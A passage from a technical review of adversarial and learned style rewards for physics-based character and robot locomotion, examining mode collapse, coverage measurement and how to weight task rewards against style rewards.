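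Policies trained on smaller datasets did worse at the task. The character reached 0.90 of the maximum task return with all the clips, 0.46 with only walking clips, and 0.63 with only running clips. The policy trained on all the clips had therefore kept both kinds of movement and used each where it helped. A designer can check whether a policy has done this by varying the command over its whole range and recording which clips the motion resembles.

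Failing to imitate some clips is a problem if the task requires the missing behaviour. *Generalized Animal Imitator* trained an AMP policy with a full set of reference motions, including several jumps, and a task reward for jumping on command. When commanded to jump on the real robot, the policy covered 0.00 m, while a policy built on previously learned skills covered 0.50 m. Missing behaviours are also a problem if the policy is meant to provide a library of skills for later tasks, since nobody knows yet which skills those tasks will need.

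### Measuring coverage

The average style reward is a poor measure of how many reference clips a policy imitates, because clumsy motion lowers it too. A more direct method is to run the policy many times and match each rollout to a reference clip.

ASE measures how often a policy imitates each of its 187 reference clips, which show everyday movement and a gladiator with a sword and shield. For every pair of successive frames in a rollout, it finds the clip that contains the most similar pair. The clip with the most matches becomes the label for the whole rollout. ASE repeats this for 1,000 rollouts and counts the labels. The rollouts were spread much more evenly over the dataset with both of ASE's variety objectives than without them.

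This method has some blind spots:

- Every rollout gets a label, even if the motion resembles none of the clips.
- Each rollout gets only one label. A character that stands still for eight seconds and swings its sword for two may count as standing.
- Rare behaviours are easy to miss. A clip that the policy performs in one rollout out of 1,000 has a 37% chance of not appearing in the sample.
- ASE plots only the 50 most frequently matched clips, so the plot reveals little about the other 137.

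ASE also measures how many transitions between clips the policy can make, by switching to a new random skill partway through each rollout. It reports that the policy makes about 10% of all possible transitions. The 187 clips form 34,969 ordered pairs, and roughly 1,000 rollouts could cover at most 3% of them, so the 10% probably refers to the 50 plotted clips, which form 2,500 pairs.

Juravsky, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *PADL*, measure coverage the other way round. They ask the policy for a particular clip, record ten seconds of motion, and calculate what fraction of the clip's frames have a close match somewhere in the rollout:

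coverage = frames of the clip within distance ε of a rollout frame / all frames of the clip

They repeat this for many values of ε, because any single limit would be arbitrary. Unlike ASE's method, this one can show that a clip is missing altogether. But it ignores the order of the frames, so a character could get a perfect score while performing the parts of a motion in the wrong order. It also can't be used on a plain AMP policy, which has no input for requesting a clip.

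### Adding a skill input

ASE gives the policy an extra input called a latent, a list of numbers that should determine which skill it performs. During training, the program draws latents at random and changes them partway through episodes. But the policy could ignore the latent and stand still, so ASE adds two objectives.

The skill discovery objective trains another network, the encoder, to estimate the latent from two successive frames of motion. The policy receives more reward when the estimate is close to the true latent. If the character stands still for every latent, its motion contains no information about the latent, so the encoder can't estimate it reliably and the reward stays low.

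The diversity objective compares the actions that the policy would choose in the same state under two different latents, z₁ and z₂. It penalizes

(difference between the action distributions / distance between z₁ and z₂ − 1)²

Similar latents should therefore lead to similar actions, and very different latents to very different ones.

ASE tests whether the skills are useful by training a second policy for each of five tasks, which controls the character only by choosing latents. The table gives the share of the maximum return that each policy reached, averaged over three training runs.

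| Task | Neither objective | Diversity only | Skill discovery only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a point with the sword | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Move at a target speed | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Move one way while facing another | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Go to a location | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Knock over an object | 0.21 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.82 |

Skill discovery accounts for most of the improvement. The diversity objective added almost nothing on these tasks, although removing it reduced the number of transitions between clips. With both objectives removed, the policy still followed a target speed well, so testing it on that task alone would hardly have revealed the lost skills.

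Both objectives reward the policy for making its skills different from one another, but not for covering the dataset. A character could stand with its sword at a slightly different angle for each latent, and the encoder might identify every latent from the angle. Juravsky and colleagues tried to control an ASE policy with written commands and found that it often had no latent for the more complicated skills. Three of the four also worked on ASE, so they know the method well. *Generalized Animal Imitator* reports, based on ASE's published video, that ASE failed to learn a jump in its dataset.

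### Requesting a particular clip

In PADL, the policy and the discriminator both receive an embedding of the requested clip. Juravsky and colleagues assign each clip its embedding before training the policy. The embedding is a list of 128 numbers that also matches the clip's written captions. The discriminator learns to give high scores only to frames from the requested clip, and low scores to the policy's motion and to frames from other clips. A natural walk therefore scores badly if the request was for a sword swing.

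In the walking and jumping example, suppose half of the requests are for walking and half are for jumping. A policy that always walks earns 0.75 when asked to walk and nothing when asked to jump, because no recording labeled as jumping shows walking. Its average is 0.375, compared with 0.556 under a shared discriminator. More importantly, attempts to jump no longer have to succeed 56% of the time to be worthwhile, because even an occasional success earns more than walking when the request is for a jump. The policy still has to discover how to jump, possibly without any reward for near misses.

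Juravsky and colleagues say that this approach reduces mode collapse compared with AMP and ASE. They offer an explanation but no coverage figures for that comparison. Their coverage test compares three ways of encoding the captions within PADL, and the learned embedding reproduced the 131 clips better than the output of a general-purpose language encoder.

A policy can also fail to perform a skill on command even though it has learned it. PADL's character swung its sword to the right when given the command "right slash", but to the left when given "right slash with sword", because the system misinterpreted the second command.

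*CALM* (2023) also conditions the discriminator, but learns the embedding and the policy together. An encoder converts two seconds of motion into a latent, and the policy must produce motion that the discriminator accepts for that latent. *CALM* compares this method with ASE on 160 clips.

| Measure | ASE | CALM |
|---|---|---|
| Diversity score | 18.6 | 19.8 |
| Motion judged similar to the requested clip | 35% | 78% |

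The diversity score comes from a classifier that predicts which clip each rollout resembles. If the classifier always assigned all its probability to one clip and the policy used n clips equally often, the score would be n, so the maximum with 160 clips is 160. The classifier will often split its probability among several similar walks, which lowers the score, so a policy that scores near 20 may be imitating more than 20 clips. Scoring the recordings themselves would show how much room a policy has to improve.

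CALM's motions were only 6% more diverse than ASE's, but it produced the requested motion more than twice as often. This suggests that ASE's main weakness in the comparison was control. ASE may have been able to perform many of the motions it failed to produce on request if given a different latent. *CALM* says that mode collapse "remains an open challenge" for its own method. For instance, when asked to stand idle, the character can make small unrealistic movements that slowly carry it across the floor.

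*C·ASE* (Dou, Chen and colleagues, 2023) divides the clips into groups of similar motions and trains the policy to perform a requested group, using a latent for variation within it. It also adjusts how often the policy practises each skill, to balance easy skills with hard ones. Because *C·ASE* also applies residual forces to the skeleton, designers should check whether the agile skills still work without them.

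All of these methods take the choice of skill away from the policy that controls the joints. A character told to walk will keep walking even when running would suit the task better, so a user, a planner or another policy has to choose the right skill. AMP's character, by contrast, learned to switch from walking to running by itself.

### One discriminator for each style

A designer can get a similar effect by training a separate discriminator for each style and using only the relevant one at any moment. This is simpler than learning an embedding, but it requires clips sorted by style and a rule for switching between discriminators. Each discriminator also has fewer clips to learn from, so it can memorize them more easily.

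*Humanoid Dodgeball* (2026) sorts 90 clips of people dodging into four groups by direction and trains a discriminator on each group. The reward comes from the discriminator for the direction in which the robot should escape, so a policy that always dodges left can't earn a good style reward when it should go right. But each group includes several styles, such as dodging upright or lowering the head and torso, and a policy could still use only the easiest one.

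*Unified Walking, Running, and Recovery for Humanoids via State-Dependent Adversarial Motion Priors* (2026) switches between three sets of reference motion according to the robot's state and command. A fallen robot earns style reward for imitating the recordings of getting up, and can't earn it by imitating a walk. The switch affects only the training reward, so the finished policy doesn't need it.

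*Generalized Animal Imitator* trains a discriminator for each of its 11 reference motions and adds tracking rewards. The researchers tested ten of the skills on a real robot. The full method produced all ten to some degree, although its canter reached only 1.49 m/s, compared with 3.87 m/s in the reference. A policy trained with only a style reward failed completely at the canter, the backflip and one of the forward jumps. A policy trained with only tracking rewards failed at the canter and the same jump, and did not turn when it was supposed to turn left.

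Policies trained with only one of the rewards lost some skills that policies trained with the combination kept. The experiments don't show how much the separate discriminators contributed, because none of the variants replaced them with a shared one.

### Balancing the clips

How the program samples the recordings affects which skills a policy can ignore with little loss of reward. *Generalized Animal Imitator* uses 11 motions that last between 32 and 500 frames. It chooses a motion first, with equal probability, so each gets 9% of the training. If it picked frames at random from the whole collection, the longest motion, a walk, would supply 20% of them and the shortest, a trot, would supply 1.3%.

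With a single ideal discriminator, a policy that never trotted would lose 0.003 of its average style reward under the first scheme and 0.024 under the second. Equal sampling makes the loss seven times as large, but it is still small. Equal sampling probably helps more by starting more episodes in the short clips, which gives the policy extra practice on them.

Sampling every clip equally can still leave some skills underrepresented. If a collection has 40 clips of walking and one of jumping, the jump gets only about 2% of the samples. To correct this, the designer would have to group the clips by skill before sampling, or give the policy more practice at whatever it does badly.

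### Larger humanoid datasets

The comparisons above all involve fewer than 200 clips, but current humanoid datasets are far larger. *Movens-Zero* (2026) introduces a collection of 5 million motion sequences that a humanoid can physically perform, totaling more than 10,000 hours. A test with 1,000 rollouts, each matched to one sequence, could cover at most 0.02% of the sequences.

Tracking controllers avoid part of the problem because they receive the target motion at every step. Luo and colleagues' controller completed nearly all of its more than 11,000 training clips, so it was not imitating only a few of them. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that ASE and CALM help preserve variety, but object that adversarial training is unstable and gives only indirect control over behaviour.

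*PDM* combines tracking with a discriminator, but its matching objective does little to stop the task policy from leaving out a small share of the behaviours. The objective penalizes the task policy for entering states that the tracking policy rarely visits. If there are two equally common behaviours, a task policy that performs only one receives a penalty of log 2, or 0.69, before weighting. If there are 187, leaving out one adds a penalty of only 0.005.

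The tracking policy also gets a reward for staying close to the task policy. *PDM* warns that if this matching is too strong, both policies can settle on the same motion while neither does its job. The paper describes latent skills as complementary to its method, since they address coverage and *PDM* addresses whether the reference motion is physically possible.

For collections of this size, counting kinds of motion is more useful than counting individual clips. The sequences in *Movens-Zero* come with matching text, video, speech and music. A designer could use the text to group the motions, request examples from every group and record which groups the policy fails to produce.

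## Balancing the task reward against the style reward

A policy that has to follow commands usually trains on a task reward and a style reward at once. It can offset a lower score on one with a higher score on the other, and the weights on the two rewards determine how much higher that score must be.

### Weights as an exchange rate

AMP adds the two rewards:

reward = task weight × task reward + style weight × style reward

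Peng and colleagues weighted the task and style rewards at 0.5 each, so a gain of 0.1 in task reward offsets a loss of 0.1 in style reward. Lessa and colleagues used 0.4 for the task and 0.6 for style on their simulated four-legged robot. With those weights, the task reward has to rise by 0.15 to offset the same loss of style reward.

The rate at which a policy can trade style reward for task reward depends on how easily it can raise each one, as well as on their weights. *Echo in the Steps* (2026), which trains a humanoid to do parkour, gives the style reward a weight of 0.25 and the reward for following the commanded velocity a weight of 2.0. The velocity reward is exp(−error²/0.25), with the error in metres per second. If the robot cuts its speed error from 0.30 to 0.22 m/s, it gains 0.25, as much as the entire style reward can provide, so this small improvement could offset the loss from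 a completely unnatural gait.

The relative weight of the two rewards matters only where they conflict. In DeepMimic's kicking task, they were mostly compatible, and a policy trained on both hit the target far more often than a policy trained on either one alone. The weights were 0.7 for imitation and 0.3 for the task. Before a hit, the task reward was exp(−4 × squared distance), so a foot 0.5 m from the target earned 0.37 and one 0.3 m away earned 0.70. A small adjustment to the recorded kick could therefore earn much more task reward without spoiling the motion.

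### The two extremes

A policy trained without a style reward can do the task very well with motions that would break any real robot. In *Adversarial Motion Priors Make Good Substitutes for Complex Reward Functions*, Escontrela, Peng and colleagues (2022) trained the four-legged Unitree A1 to follow a commanded velocity, using 4.5 seconds of a German Shepherd pacing, trotting, cantering and turning as style data. They weighted style at 0.65 and the task at 0.35, and compared the resulting policy with one that had no style reward and one that had 13 hand-written style terms.

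The table shows average speeds in metres per second and the cost of transport, which is mechanical power divided by weight times speed.

| Commanded speed | Speed, AMP | Speed, hand-written style | Speed, no style | Cost, AMP | Cost, hand-written style | Cost, no style |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 1.07 | 1.54 | 14.03 |
| 0.8 | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.93 | 1.37 | 8.00 |
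| 1.2 | 1.11 | 1.28 | 1.22 | 1.02 | 1.40 | 6.05 |
| 1.6 | 1.52 | 1.67 | 1.61 | 1.12 | 1.41 | 5.18 |

The policy trained without a style reward matched most of the commanded speeds best, but it moved by vibrating its legs against the ground and used 5 to 13 times as much energy as the AMP policy. Escontrela and colleagues considered this motion too violent to run on the real robot. The AMP policy worked on the real A1 but always moved slightly slower than commanded in the simulated test.

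The relative weights of the task and style rewards may explain why the policy walks too slowly. The velocity term is exp(−error), so walking 0.08 m/s too slowly lowers it by 0.077. Even if the whole task reward came from this term, a style gain of 0.04 would offset the loss. But the experiment used only one pair of weights, so it doesn't show whether a heavier task weight would have corrected the speed.

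At the other extreme, a policy moves naturally but fails at the task. Cheng and colleagues trained a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid to return tennis balls, using an AMP style reward learned from recordings of real strokes. The robot hit only 3% of the balls. They measured motion quality as the Fréchet distance between the distributions of the policy's motion and the recorded motion, scaled so that 1 is the distance between two sets of recordings. The AMP policies scored 9, compared with 311 for policies without a style reward.

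A lower style weight probably wouldn't have produced a good player, because policies trained on the task reward alone hit only 8% of the balls. The style reward was available at every step, but the reward for hitting was available only within about 0.1 seconds of contact, so the policy rarely earned it by chance.

*Echo in the Steps* adds a "Don't Wait" penalty that discourages a robot from ignoring a command to walk forward. If the commanded speed is above 0.3 m/s, the robot loses 1.5 per step for moving at less than 0.15 m/s, 3.0 for moving backwards, and 4.5 for moving backwards faster than 0.15 m/s. Without the penalty, a robot that stopped in front of an obstacle would keep its reward of 3.0 per step for staying upright, while an attempt to cross might end in a fall. But a robot that creeps forward at 0.16 m/s avoids the penalty entirely. Only the velocity reward then encourages it to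 speed up, and that reward barely increases with speed when the robot is far below the commanded speed.

### When the recordings limit the task

The choice of recordings can limit task performance even if the reward weights are reasonable. In AMP, a character had to move at commanded speeds of 1 to 5 m/s. Policies trained with only walking recordings could not reach the higher speeds, and those trained with only running recordings could not go slowly enough. Both earned far less task return than policies trained with varied recordings, which reached 0.90 of the maximum.

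An unusual style doesn't have to limit the task return if the recordings contain movements that suit the commands. With a single clip of a zombie walk, the character earned 0.94 on the same task, because Peng and colleagues fixed the commanded speed at 1 m/s for slow styles. When it had to dribble a ball to a target, the character earned 0.60 with the zombie clip and 0.78 with the varied recordings.

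The relative weights of the two rewards don't fully explain why the walking policies never ran. An ideal discriminator gives a style reward of 0.75 for perfectly imitating the walking clips and zero for running, which the clips don't include. With equal weights, running would therefore earn more in total whenever it raised the task reward by more than 0.75. Walking probably earns very little task reward when the commanded speed is 5 m/s, so a good run might well have earned more. But a half-learned run would lose style reward before it gained much speed, so training may never have reached a good one. A lower style weight would reduce the loss from running, but without running clips, the style reward could not teach the character to run naturally.

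### The rate drifts during training

The formula for the task reward stays fixed while the discriminator keeps learning, so the amount of style reward a policy loses by moving badly changes even with constant weights on the two rewards.

Suppose a policy can walk naturally or with stiff knees, and stiff knees help it follow the command. The table gives AMP's style reward for both gaits at three possible stages of the discriminator's training.

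| Discriminator | Score, stiff walk | Score, natural walk | Style reward, stiff walk | Style reward, natural walk | Cost of stiff knees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Still weak | −0.2 | 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.84 | 0.20 |
| Well trained | −0.9 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Scores nearly everything −1 | −1 | −0.95 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

With equal weights, a task gain of 0.3 would exceed the style reward lost to stiff knees under the weak discriminator but not under the well-trained one. If the discriminator then learned to recognize the simulated robot by some irrelevant detail and gave both gaits low scores, stiff knees would again give the higher total reward. Weights chosen after a short training run may therefore not suit a long one.

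Logging only the total reward hides this drift. Lessa and colleagues plot the discriminator's reward separately, which shows when the balance shifts. But the average style reward doesn't show how much reward the policy would lose by moving badly. A designer could measure that by using the discriminator to score a few fixed clips of good and bad motion at regular intervals during training.

### Trying different weights on humanoids

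*Learning to Walk in Costume* (2025) varied the style weight for a walking humanoid whose appearance constrains its design. As the weight rose from 0.4 to 0.7 and then 0.9, the overall performance score fell from 0.733 to 0.729 and then 0.719, and the safety score fell from 0.720 to 0.696 and then 0.679. The motion became more human-like, and its style score from the discriminator improved from −0.420 to −0.372. Every policy was scored with the same baseline discriminator, so the style scores are comparable across training runs.

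The overall scores differ by only 2%, which could easily be variation between training runs. The fall in safety is larger and in the expected direction. The weight therefore seems to matter little for walking within this range.

The balance between the two rewards matters much more when the recordings don't match the task. In *Constrained Style Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations under Task Optimality*, Wen, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated GR1 humanoid to cross flat ground, stairs and stepping stones, using reference motion from flat ground only. When the style reward had half of the total weight, the policy imitated well but failed on the stairs and the stepping stones. A style weight of 0.2 led to weaker imitation. No single weight in their comparison worked well for both imitation and the task.

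By contrast, *T-GMP* (2026), which trains humanoids to walk on varied terrain, reports that adding a style reward made the policy much less sensitive to the reward weights. The two findings are compatible. A style reward rules out many strange gaits, so the designer no longer has to balance a long list of penalties for jerky movement, wasted energy and bad posture. But the designer can still get the balance between style and task wrong, especially on terrain with no recorded motion.

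Designers still often choose this balance by hand. *Manipulate as Human* (2025), which uses an AMP reward to teach robots to handle tools, sets the proportion manually before training. Other systems change how the two rewards combine, and each change creates new ways for a policy to exploit the rewards.

### A value function for each reward

Xu and colleagues combine the rewards later in the calculation. PPO normally adds them first, and a single value network, or critic, predicts the total. Xu and colleagues give each reward its own critic, which produces a separate advantage for that reward. The advantage measures how much better an action turned out than the critic predicted. They then standardize each advantage and add them:

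combined advantage = sum over rewards of weight × (advantage − its mean) / its standard deviation

The weights now balance task and style in standard deviations. With equal weights, an action that is one standard deviation better than usual for the task can make up for being one standard deviation worse for style. If all the discriminator's rewards shrink to a tenth, their standard deviation does too, so style keeps the same influence on the policy.

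They compared this with summing the rewards, over ten training runs for each task. In one task, a character had to punch with its upper body while running with its legs. With summed rewards, the policy almost stopped learning to run, and training favored punching, which also went poorly. Separate critics reduced both errors together, to 0.17 m for the punch and 0.14 m for the run. In tasks that combined aiming a toy pistol with moving to a target, the policy trained on summed rewards quickly learned to aim but held the pistol unnaturally and failed at the other goals.

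These effects are large, but a plain sum is a weak baseline, and carefully chosen weights might have closed some of the gap. *APEX* (2025) tests sensitivity to weights more directly, on legged robots that track reference motions. It uses one critic for imitation and another for the task and the penalties on rough movement. When it varied the size of the rewards, policies with a single critic became much worse when the velocity reward was strong, while those with separate critics stayed accurate.

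Recent humanoid systems have adopted the idea. *CWI* (2026), which trains humanoids to walk and squat while moving their arms, uses separate critics partly because the discriminator's reward varies so much. The designer still has to choose the weights. *SSR* (2026), which trains humanoids to cross difficult ground, gives the locomotion advantage a weight of 1.0, foot placement 0.25 and style 0.2. With these weights, an action that is one standard deviation worse for locomotion has to be five standard deviations better for style to make up for it.

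Standardizing creates a new weakness, because it makes trivial differences count as much as important ones. Suppose a policy already follows its command almost perfectly, so its task advantages have a standard deviation of 0.001, while its style advantages have one of 0.1. With equal weights, a task gain of 0.001 offsets a style loss of 0.1. The policy could make its gait visibly worse for an imperceptible improvement in speed. Standardizing also amplifies random noise in a nearly constant reward. Setting a minimum for the standard deviation would limit both problems.

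### Multiplying the rewards

For walking tasks, Cheng and colleagues multiply the rewards instead:

reward = task × (β + (1 − β) × style) × smoothness

The smoothness term is close to 1 when the policy's actions change little from step to step. The constant β, between 0 and 1, sets a floor so that an unnatural policy keeps part of its task reward and can still learn early in training.

If β is 0, the total reward is the product of the task and style rewards, so it is zero whenever either one is zero. How much task reward a policy can give up for a gain in style depends on the current values of both. A policy with a task reward of 0.9 and a style reward of 0.3 gets 0.27. If it raises its style reward to 0.4, its task reward can fall to 0.675 without lowering the product, so a style gain of 0.1 offsets a task loss of 0.225. When the style reward is the higher of the two, a small gain in task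 reward can offset a larger loss in style reward.

The floor weakens this protection. With β = 0.3, a policy that does the task perfectly with no style gets 0.30, while one with a style reward of 0.8 but a task reward of only 0.3 gets 0.26. If the task is hard to do naturally, training may therefore favor unnatural motion. A lower floor would discourage this, but it would also reduce the reward that a policy can learn from early in training.

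Multiplying the task reward by the style reward fails more dangerously when the task reward can be negative. Many locomotion rewards penalize torque, collisions or falls. If the task total is −1, a style factor of 0.9 gives −0.9 and a factor of 0.3 gives −0.3, so the policy earns more reward by moving less naturally. Cheng and colleagues avoid this by keeping the task reward between 0 and 1.

In a goal-reaching test, policies trained with the task and style rewards multiplied together completed the task about as well as policies trained without a style reward. Their Fréchet distance was 5.4, compared with 233 for the policies without a style reward. This comparison tests the whole method, including a style reward quite different from AMP's, so it doesn't show that multiplying the rewards works better than adding them.

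### A minimum for the task

Wen and colleagues don't set a fixed price for style. Their method, ConsMimic, maximizes style on the condition that the task return stays above a fraction α of the best that the policy has achieved. A multiplier λ enforces the condition. It rises when the task return is below the limit and falls when the return is above it. Like Xu and colleagues, they use separate critics and standardized advantages:

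advantage = s × task advantage + (1 − s) × style advantage

Here s = 1/(1 + exp(−λ)), which keeps the task's share of the influence between 0 and 1. In this formulation λ can't be negative, so that share is always at least half.

The policy first trains on the task reward alone, which gives an initial estimate of the best possible task return. Training then adds the style reward, and the estimate rises whenever the policy's task return exceeds it. Without the first stage, the designer would have to guess the best return. If the guess were too high, no policy could meet the condition, and if it were too low, the policy could neglect the task.

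The tests covered six tasks with a robot arm, the four-legged ANYmal and the GR1, with five training runs for each. The method earned about as much task reward as policies trained on the task alone, and it imitated the recordings better than every other policy that could do the task. On the arm, the policy ignored the recorded style when α was 1.0, kept some of it at 0.9 and adopted it fully at 0.8.

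Running at 2 m/s, the real ANYmal used 1,143 joules per run with ConsMimic and 1,337 with a task-only policy. The 14.5% saving is uncertain because the standard deviations were about 450 and 515 joules.

The condition applies to the average return, so a policy could meet it while failing on some commands. With ten equally common commands and an α of 0.9, for example, the policy could ignore one command and do the other nine perfectly. Training would favor this if the recordings didn't suit that command, because ignoring it would improve the style reward. Setting a separate minimum return for each type of command or terrain would prevent this.

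A lucky measurement can cause the opposite problem, because the estimate of the best return never falls. If a policy's true return is 100 but one batch averages 110, an α of 0.95 sets the minimum at 104.5. The policy can't sustain that return, so λ keeps rising and the style reward loses influence.

Protecting the task reward also doesn't ensure that a policy learns the whole style. Wen and colleagues found that GR1 policies could repeat only part of the walking cycle, which made the gait lopsided. To correct this, they also trained the discriminator on mirrored motion and averaged the rewards it gave each movement and its mirror image. On the stairs, this raised a symmetry score from 0.741 to 0.811.

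A designer could instead set a minimum style reward and maximize the task reward, but an AMP discriminator makes this difficult. No policy can average a style reward above 0.75 against an ideal discriminator, so no policy could sustain a minimum of 0.8. Against a weak discriminator, a clumsy policy might meet that minimum. The same minimum would therefore be too strict at some points in training and too lenient at others.

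### Changing the balance over time

ConsMimic's multiplier adapts the balance between the two rewards during training. *DAMP* also adjusts it dynamically and reports that this makes humanoid walking more robust in complex environments. A simpler schedule might start with a high style weight, to teach a natural gait, and then increase the task weight.

The reward at the end of training determines what a policy keeps, so the policy can lose what it learned under earlier reward weights. *APEX* guides the robot's actions towards an expert's early in training, then gradually removes this guidance. It describes a related problem, in which the policy can drift away from the intended motion if the task reward dominates by the time the guidance fades. The separate critics help prevent this by keeping imitation relevant throughout training. Designers should therefore check the style again at the end,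 even if the policy moved well halfway through.

### Style for some joints or phases

When the task needs the arms but the recordings show only walking, a designer can apply the style reward to the legs alone. Cheng and colleagues measured what happens to the joints that such a reward leaves out. They trained the G1 to walk to a goal in 14 unusual styles, with the style reward applied to only one half of the body. The table gives the Fréchet distance to the recordings for each half (lower is closer).

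| Style reward covers | Lower body | Upper body |
|---|---|---|
| Full body | 6.3 | 16.7 |
| Lower body only | 9.0 | 735 |
| Upper body only | 112 | 17.5 |

The half of the body that the style reward covered stayed close to the recordings, while the other half, free to move in any convenient way, drifted far from them. All the policies reached their goals, so the full-body style reward had not hindered the task in this test, and removing part of it brought no benefit.

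*CWI* gives its discriminators only the leg motion and uses a tracking reward to guide the arms and upper body. This lets the robot walk naturally while its arms make movements that no walking clip contains, although the arms and legs may move out of sync.

In *Adversarial Locomotion and Motion Imitation for Humanoid Policy Learning*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025) train two policies for the Unitree H1-2. One uses 12 leg joints to follow velocity commands, and the other uses nine arm and waist joints to track recorded motion. Because each policy has its own reward, the leg policy can't sacrifice balance for arm accuracy.

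The two policies can still interfere with each other. Shi and colleagues wanted the upper body to disturb the legs during training so the robot would learn to balance. When they rewarded an unrestricted upper-body policy for making the legs fail, it could end episodes early or hit the legs. They replaced this reward with a selection of increasingly disruptive recorded motions. The motions get harder when the robot stays up, on average, for at least 80% of the maximum time and easier when it doesn't.

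A designer can also switch the style reward by phase, as *Unified Walking, Running, and Recovery for Humanoids via State-Dependent Adversarial Motion Priors* does when a robot falls. Its discriminator for walking and running receives the commanded speed, so it favours walking when that speed is low and running when it is high.

When the robot's state determines which discriminator applies, the policy can influence the choice. If getting up earned a style reward of 0.7 and walking only 0.4, the robot could earn more style reward by staying half fallen. The velocity reward and a penalty for falling can prevent this if they are large enough. *CWI* chooses between its walking and squatting discriminators according to the command, which the policy can't change.

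Giving the discriminator information about the task can also remove much of the conflict. In the tennis experiment, Cheng and colleagues gave AMP's discriminator the contact point, the direction in which the ball should leave and the time until contact. The policies then hit 59% of the balls instead of 3%, and their Fréchet distance fell from 9.0 to 5.6. A well-formed swing at the wrong time no longer scored well, so the style reward encouraged the policy to prepare for the ball. But the contact point is measured from the robot's pelvis, so it changes when the robot moves. If the robot stands where no recorded player stood, the discriminator has to score a situation outside its training recordings, and the policy may learn a useless swing that scores highly there.

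## Style rewards learned before the policy is trained

AMP's style reward keeps changing because the discriminator trains alongside the policy. Several newer methods instead learn a model of natural motion from the recordings alone, freeze it, and reward the policy for staying close to it. Training the policy doesn't change this reward, and designers can reuse it for new tasks without the original recordings. But the reward also isn't corrected when the policy finds a way to exploit it, so the exploit keeps scoring well.

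### Learning from blurred recordings

Diwan, Urain and colleagues (2025) argue in *Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)* that a discriminator learns only to separate the recordings from the policy's current motion, so its scores for any other motion are arbitrary. When they paused an AMP walking policy and kept training its discriminator, the rewards for the unchanged policy still varied widely. In a master's thesis on the method, Diwan (2024) shows an AMP policy for a mummy-style walk getting worse at 16 million samples, although it eventually learned the walk.

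NEAR works in three steps:

1. The program takes pairs of successive states from the recordings and adds random noise to them. It uses 50 noise levels, with standard deviations σ from 20 down to 0.01.
2. A network learns an energy e for these noisy pairs, a single number that measures how far a pair is from the recordings.
3. PPO trains the policy with the energy as its reward. Training starts at the blurriest level. It moves to a sharper one when the average energy has improved by a set percentage, and back to a blurrier one if the energy gets worse by that percentage.

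The second step uses denoising score matching, which minimizes

loss = ½ × average size of ((x′ − x) / σ² − slope of e at x′)

Here x is a recorded pair and x′ is its noisy copy. The first term points from the recorded pair to the noisy one, so a network with the right slope gives the direction back to natural motion. Diwan and colleagues then flip the sign of the energy so it is highest near the recordings. Ideally, the flipped energy equals the logarithm of how common a motion is in the noisy data, plus a constant.

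Blurring gives the policy some reward for getting closer to the recorded motion, whereas an ideal discriminator gives no reward for a near miss. If the only recorded value is 0, the ideal energy at distance d is −d²/(2σ²), which keeps rising until the motion matches the recording. But when the blur is very large, the energy is almost the same for good motion and perfect motion. Closing the last unit of distance adds only 0.00125 at σ = 20, compared with 50 at σ = 0.1.

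Switching levels is meant to combine the advantages of both, but it made little difference for walking and running. On a difficult one-legged crane pose, it lowered the average pose error from 1.38 to 0.94 m, although the results without switching varied a lot between runs. The effect may be small partly because all 50 levels share one network, whose output the program divides by each level's σ. In the program as written, each switch to a sharper level multiplies every energy by about 1.17 and can't change which of two motions scores higher.

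### NEAR compared with AMP

Diwan and colleagues trained five policies per method on each of six motions, using only the style reward. The table gives the pose error in metres, with its standard deviation across runs, and the pelvis speed in metres per second.

| Motion (clips) | Pose error, NEAR | Pose error, AMP | Speed, NEAR | Speed, AMP | Speed, recording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk (74) | 0.51 ± 0.15 | 0.51 ± 0.07 | 1.25 | 1.87 | 1.31 |
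| Run (26) | 0.62 ± 0.17 | 0.65 ± 0.01 | 3.52 | 3.79 | 3.55 |
| Left punch (19) | 0.37 ± 0.05 | 0.32 ± 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.16 |
| Crane pose (3) | 0.94 ± 0.15 | 0.82 ± 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Mummy walk (1) | 0.66 ± 0.39 | 0.41 ± 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.98 | 0.73 |
| Spin kick (1) | 0.78 ± 0.05 | 0.58 ± 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 1.05 |

NEAR matched AMP on the two motions with the most clips and had larger pose errors on the other four. Diwan and colleagues explain that NEAR has to learn the whole distribution of the recordings, which is hard with one clip, while a discriminator only has to classify.

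NEAR's movements were closer to the recordings in smoothness on four of the six motions, but a movement can match a recording's smoothness without matching its speed. On the mummy walk, NEAR's smoothness score was −4.72 and the recording's was −4.71, yet the character moved at less than half the recorded speed.

NEAR's results also varied more between runs than AMP's on five of the six motions, even though NEAR was designed to remove instability. Keeping the noise level fixed didn't reduce the variation, but adding a simple task reward for moving forward and staying upright lowered the standard deviation of the pose error to 0.02 for walking and 0.04 for running. The style reward alone may have left the policy several quite different ways to score well.

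With more specific task rewards, NEAR achieved a higher return than AMP for walking to a target (2.75 against 2.23) and running to one (1.74 against −0.15). AMP did slightly better when the character also had to punch the target (3.85 against 3.60).

The AMP baseline used a cross-entropy loss instead of AMP's original least-squares loss, which may have made it less stable. The pose errors and smoothness scores come from the 20 highest-scoring of several thousand test episodes, so they don't describe typical performance.

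### Rewarding motion that a diffusion model can restore

A diffusion model is a network that learns to remove noise from data, and is best known for generating images. Mu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SMP*, train one on ten-frame windows of recorded motion. During policy training, the program adds random noise ε to the character's last ten frames, and the frozen model estimates that noise as ε̂. The reward is

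reward = exp(−w × squared size of (ε̂ − ε))

where w is a constant. If the motion is natural, the model can separate it from the noise fairly accurately. If the character walks with stiff knees, a model trained on normal walking will treat part of the stiffness as noise, and its estimate will be wrong.

This estimate also implies a cleaned-up version of the motion, and the error is proportional to the difference between that version and the original. SMP (score-matching motion priors) is therefore similar to a tracking reward, as Cheng and colleagues point out, but its reference is the cleaned-up version of the character's own motion.

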